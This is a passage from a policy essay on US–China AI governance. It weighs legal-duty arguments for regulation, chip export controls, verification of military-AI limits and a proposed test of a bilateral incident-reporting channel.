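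The third step sets a very low bar. Almost no risk is exactly zero, including the risk that a harmless-looking particle physics experiment destroys the planet. If any chance above zero created a legal duty, governments would have more duties than they could carry out. The argument works better if it requires the danger to be plausible. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 make that requirement easier to meet for at least some catastrophes.

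Even if all the steps hold, the conclusion leaves open how much governments should regulate. Publishing a report and banning frontier AI would both count as regulatory action. Druzin and colleagues complain that existing rules don't address extinction. They cite the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI, whose principles were "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality". Their complaint is less accurate now. In 2025 California required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed loss of control among the risks that developers should assess.

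The argument could still be useful, as the doctors' argument was to Gorbachev. An official who wants to regulate AI can say that her country has a legal duty to do so, which sounds less weak than saying she is frightened. The article discloses that Druzin signed the extinction statement, so he plainly hopes the argument will be used this way. But the argument won't restrain a government that doesn't want to regulate, because no court can make Washington or Beijing do so.

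### Is misunderstanding the main obstacle?

In 2020 Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues in Britain and China argued that mistrust and misunderstanding between cultures may be a bigger barrier to cooperation on AI than deep differences in values. They thought people could agree on practical rules while disagreeing about principles, and recommended translating important documents, exchanging researchers and rotating major conferences between continents.

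The International Dialogues on AI Safety come close to following that advice, and the Beijing red lines show that it can work. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five fairly specific limits. But they already cared about the danger and had no chip industry or army to protect. Language and culture didn't prevent them from agreeing, but governments that understood each other equally well might still disagree.

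Events around the Shenzhen summit suggest that competition matters more. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The purpose was to keep China behind and Chinese officials knew it, so neither side had misunderstood the other. Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who thought it clear that the summit would not change the American choice to compete.

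Bessent also said that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition. If he's right, that may be why it was possible. Generals don't usually want machines to start wars without their approval, so both governments may have promised only what they already intended. According to Yeni Şafak, he has suggested similar topics for later talks, including AI agents that nobody can control and terrorists who use AI to obtain biological weapons. Neither government would benefit from either of these.

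A third possibility is that governments would accept limits if they could verify them. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors can count chips. But a company can rent chips abroad without owning any, and a finished model can be copied quickly. The Shenzhen rule would be even harder to check. To find out whether a human really takes part in military decisions, inspectors would have to watch the other side's command system at work, which no army would allow. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale.

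Anders Sandberg thinks people lack knowledge more than principles, which suggests a fourth obstacle. He supports speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, but points out that this works only if people recognise in time what he calls a technological hinge, a moment when they can still intervene and doing so would matter.

The incidents of July 2026, in which AI agents attacked real targets, give Sandberg's view less support than their timing suggests. The dialogue began two months later, but Trump and Xi had been discussing AI since May, so the incidents may have made the talks more urgent but can't have started them. His view is also hard to reconcile with the chip restrictions, because the American officials who wrote them think they know exactly what moment this is and have concluded that they should win.

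### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Most of what the two governments have done so far fits several explanations. They would probably reach only a vague, unwritten agreement if they misunderstood each other, if they were competing, or if they had no way to verify compliance with a better one.

The new channel for reporting incidents could produce clearer evidence, because using it is risky for a government. A government that reports an incident may embarrass one of its companies or reveal what its models can do. Suppose that over the next two years both countries have several serious incidents, and that outsiders eventually learn about most of them.

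| Main obstacle | What would happen in the channel | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Each side reports events that the other thinks irrelevant | Joint definitions and examples |
| Competition | Both recognise the incidents but keep quiet about the revealing ones | A deal that makes silence more costly than reporting |
| Verification | Reports arrive, but the other side doesn't believe them | Inspectors, or technical evidence that both trust |
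| Not knowing when to act | Reports arrive late because officials missed the signs | Better monitoring and tests |

More than one of these could happen, and the outside world may hear about only some of it. An easier test would not require waiting for an accident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that people still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war or make one worse, and that they should work these out first. American and Chinese officials could each take the same twenty hypothetical incidents and independently mark which ones they would report and how quickly. If they disagreed about twelve, it would be worth spending a year on definitions, but if they agreed about eighteen and then stayed silent when a real one happened, better translation wouldn't help.
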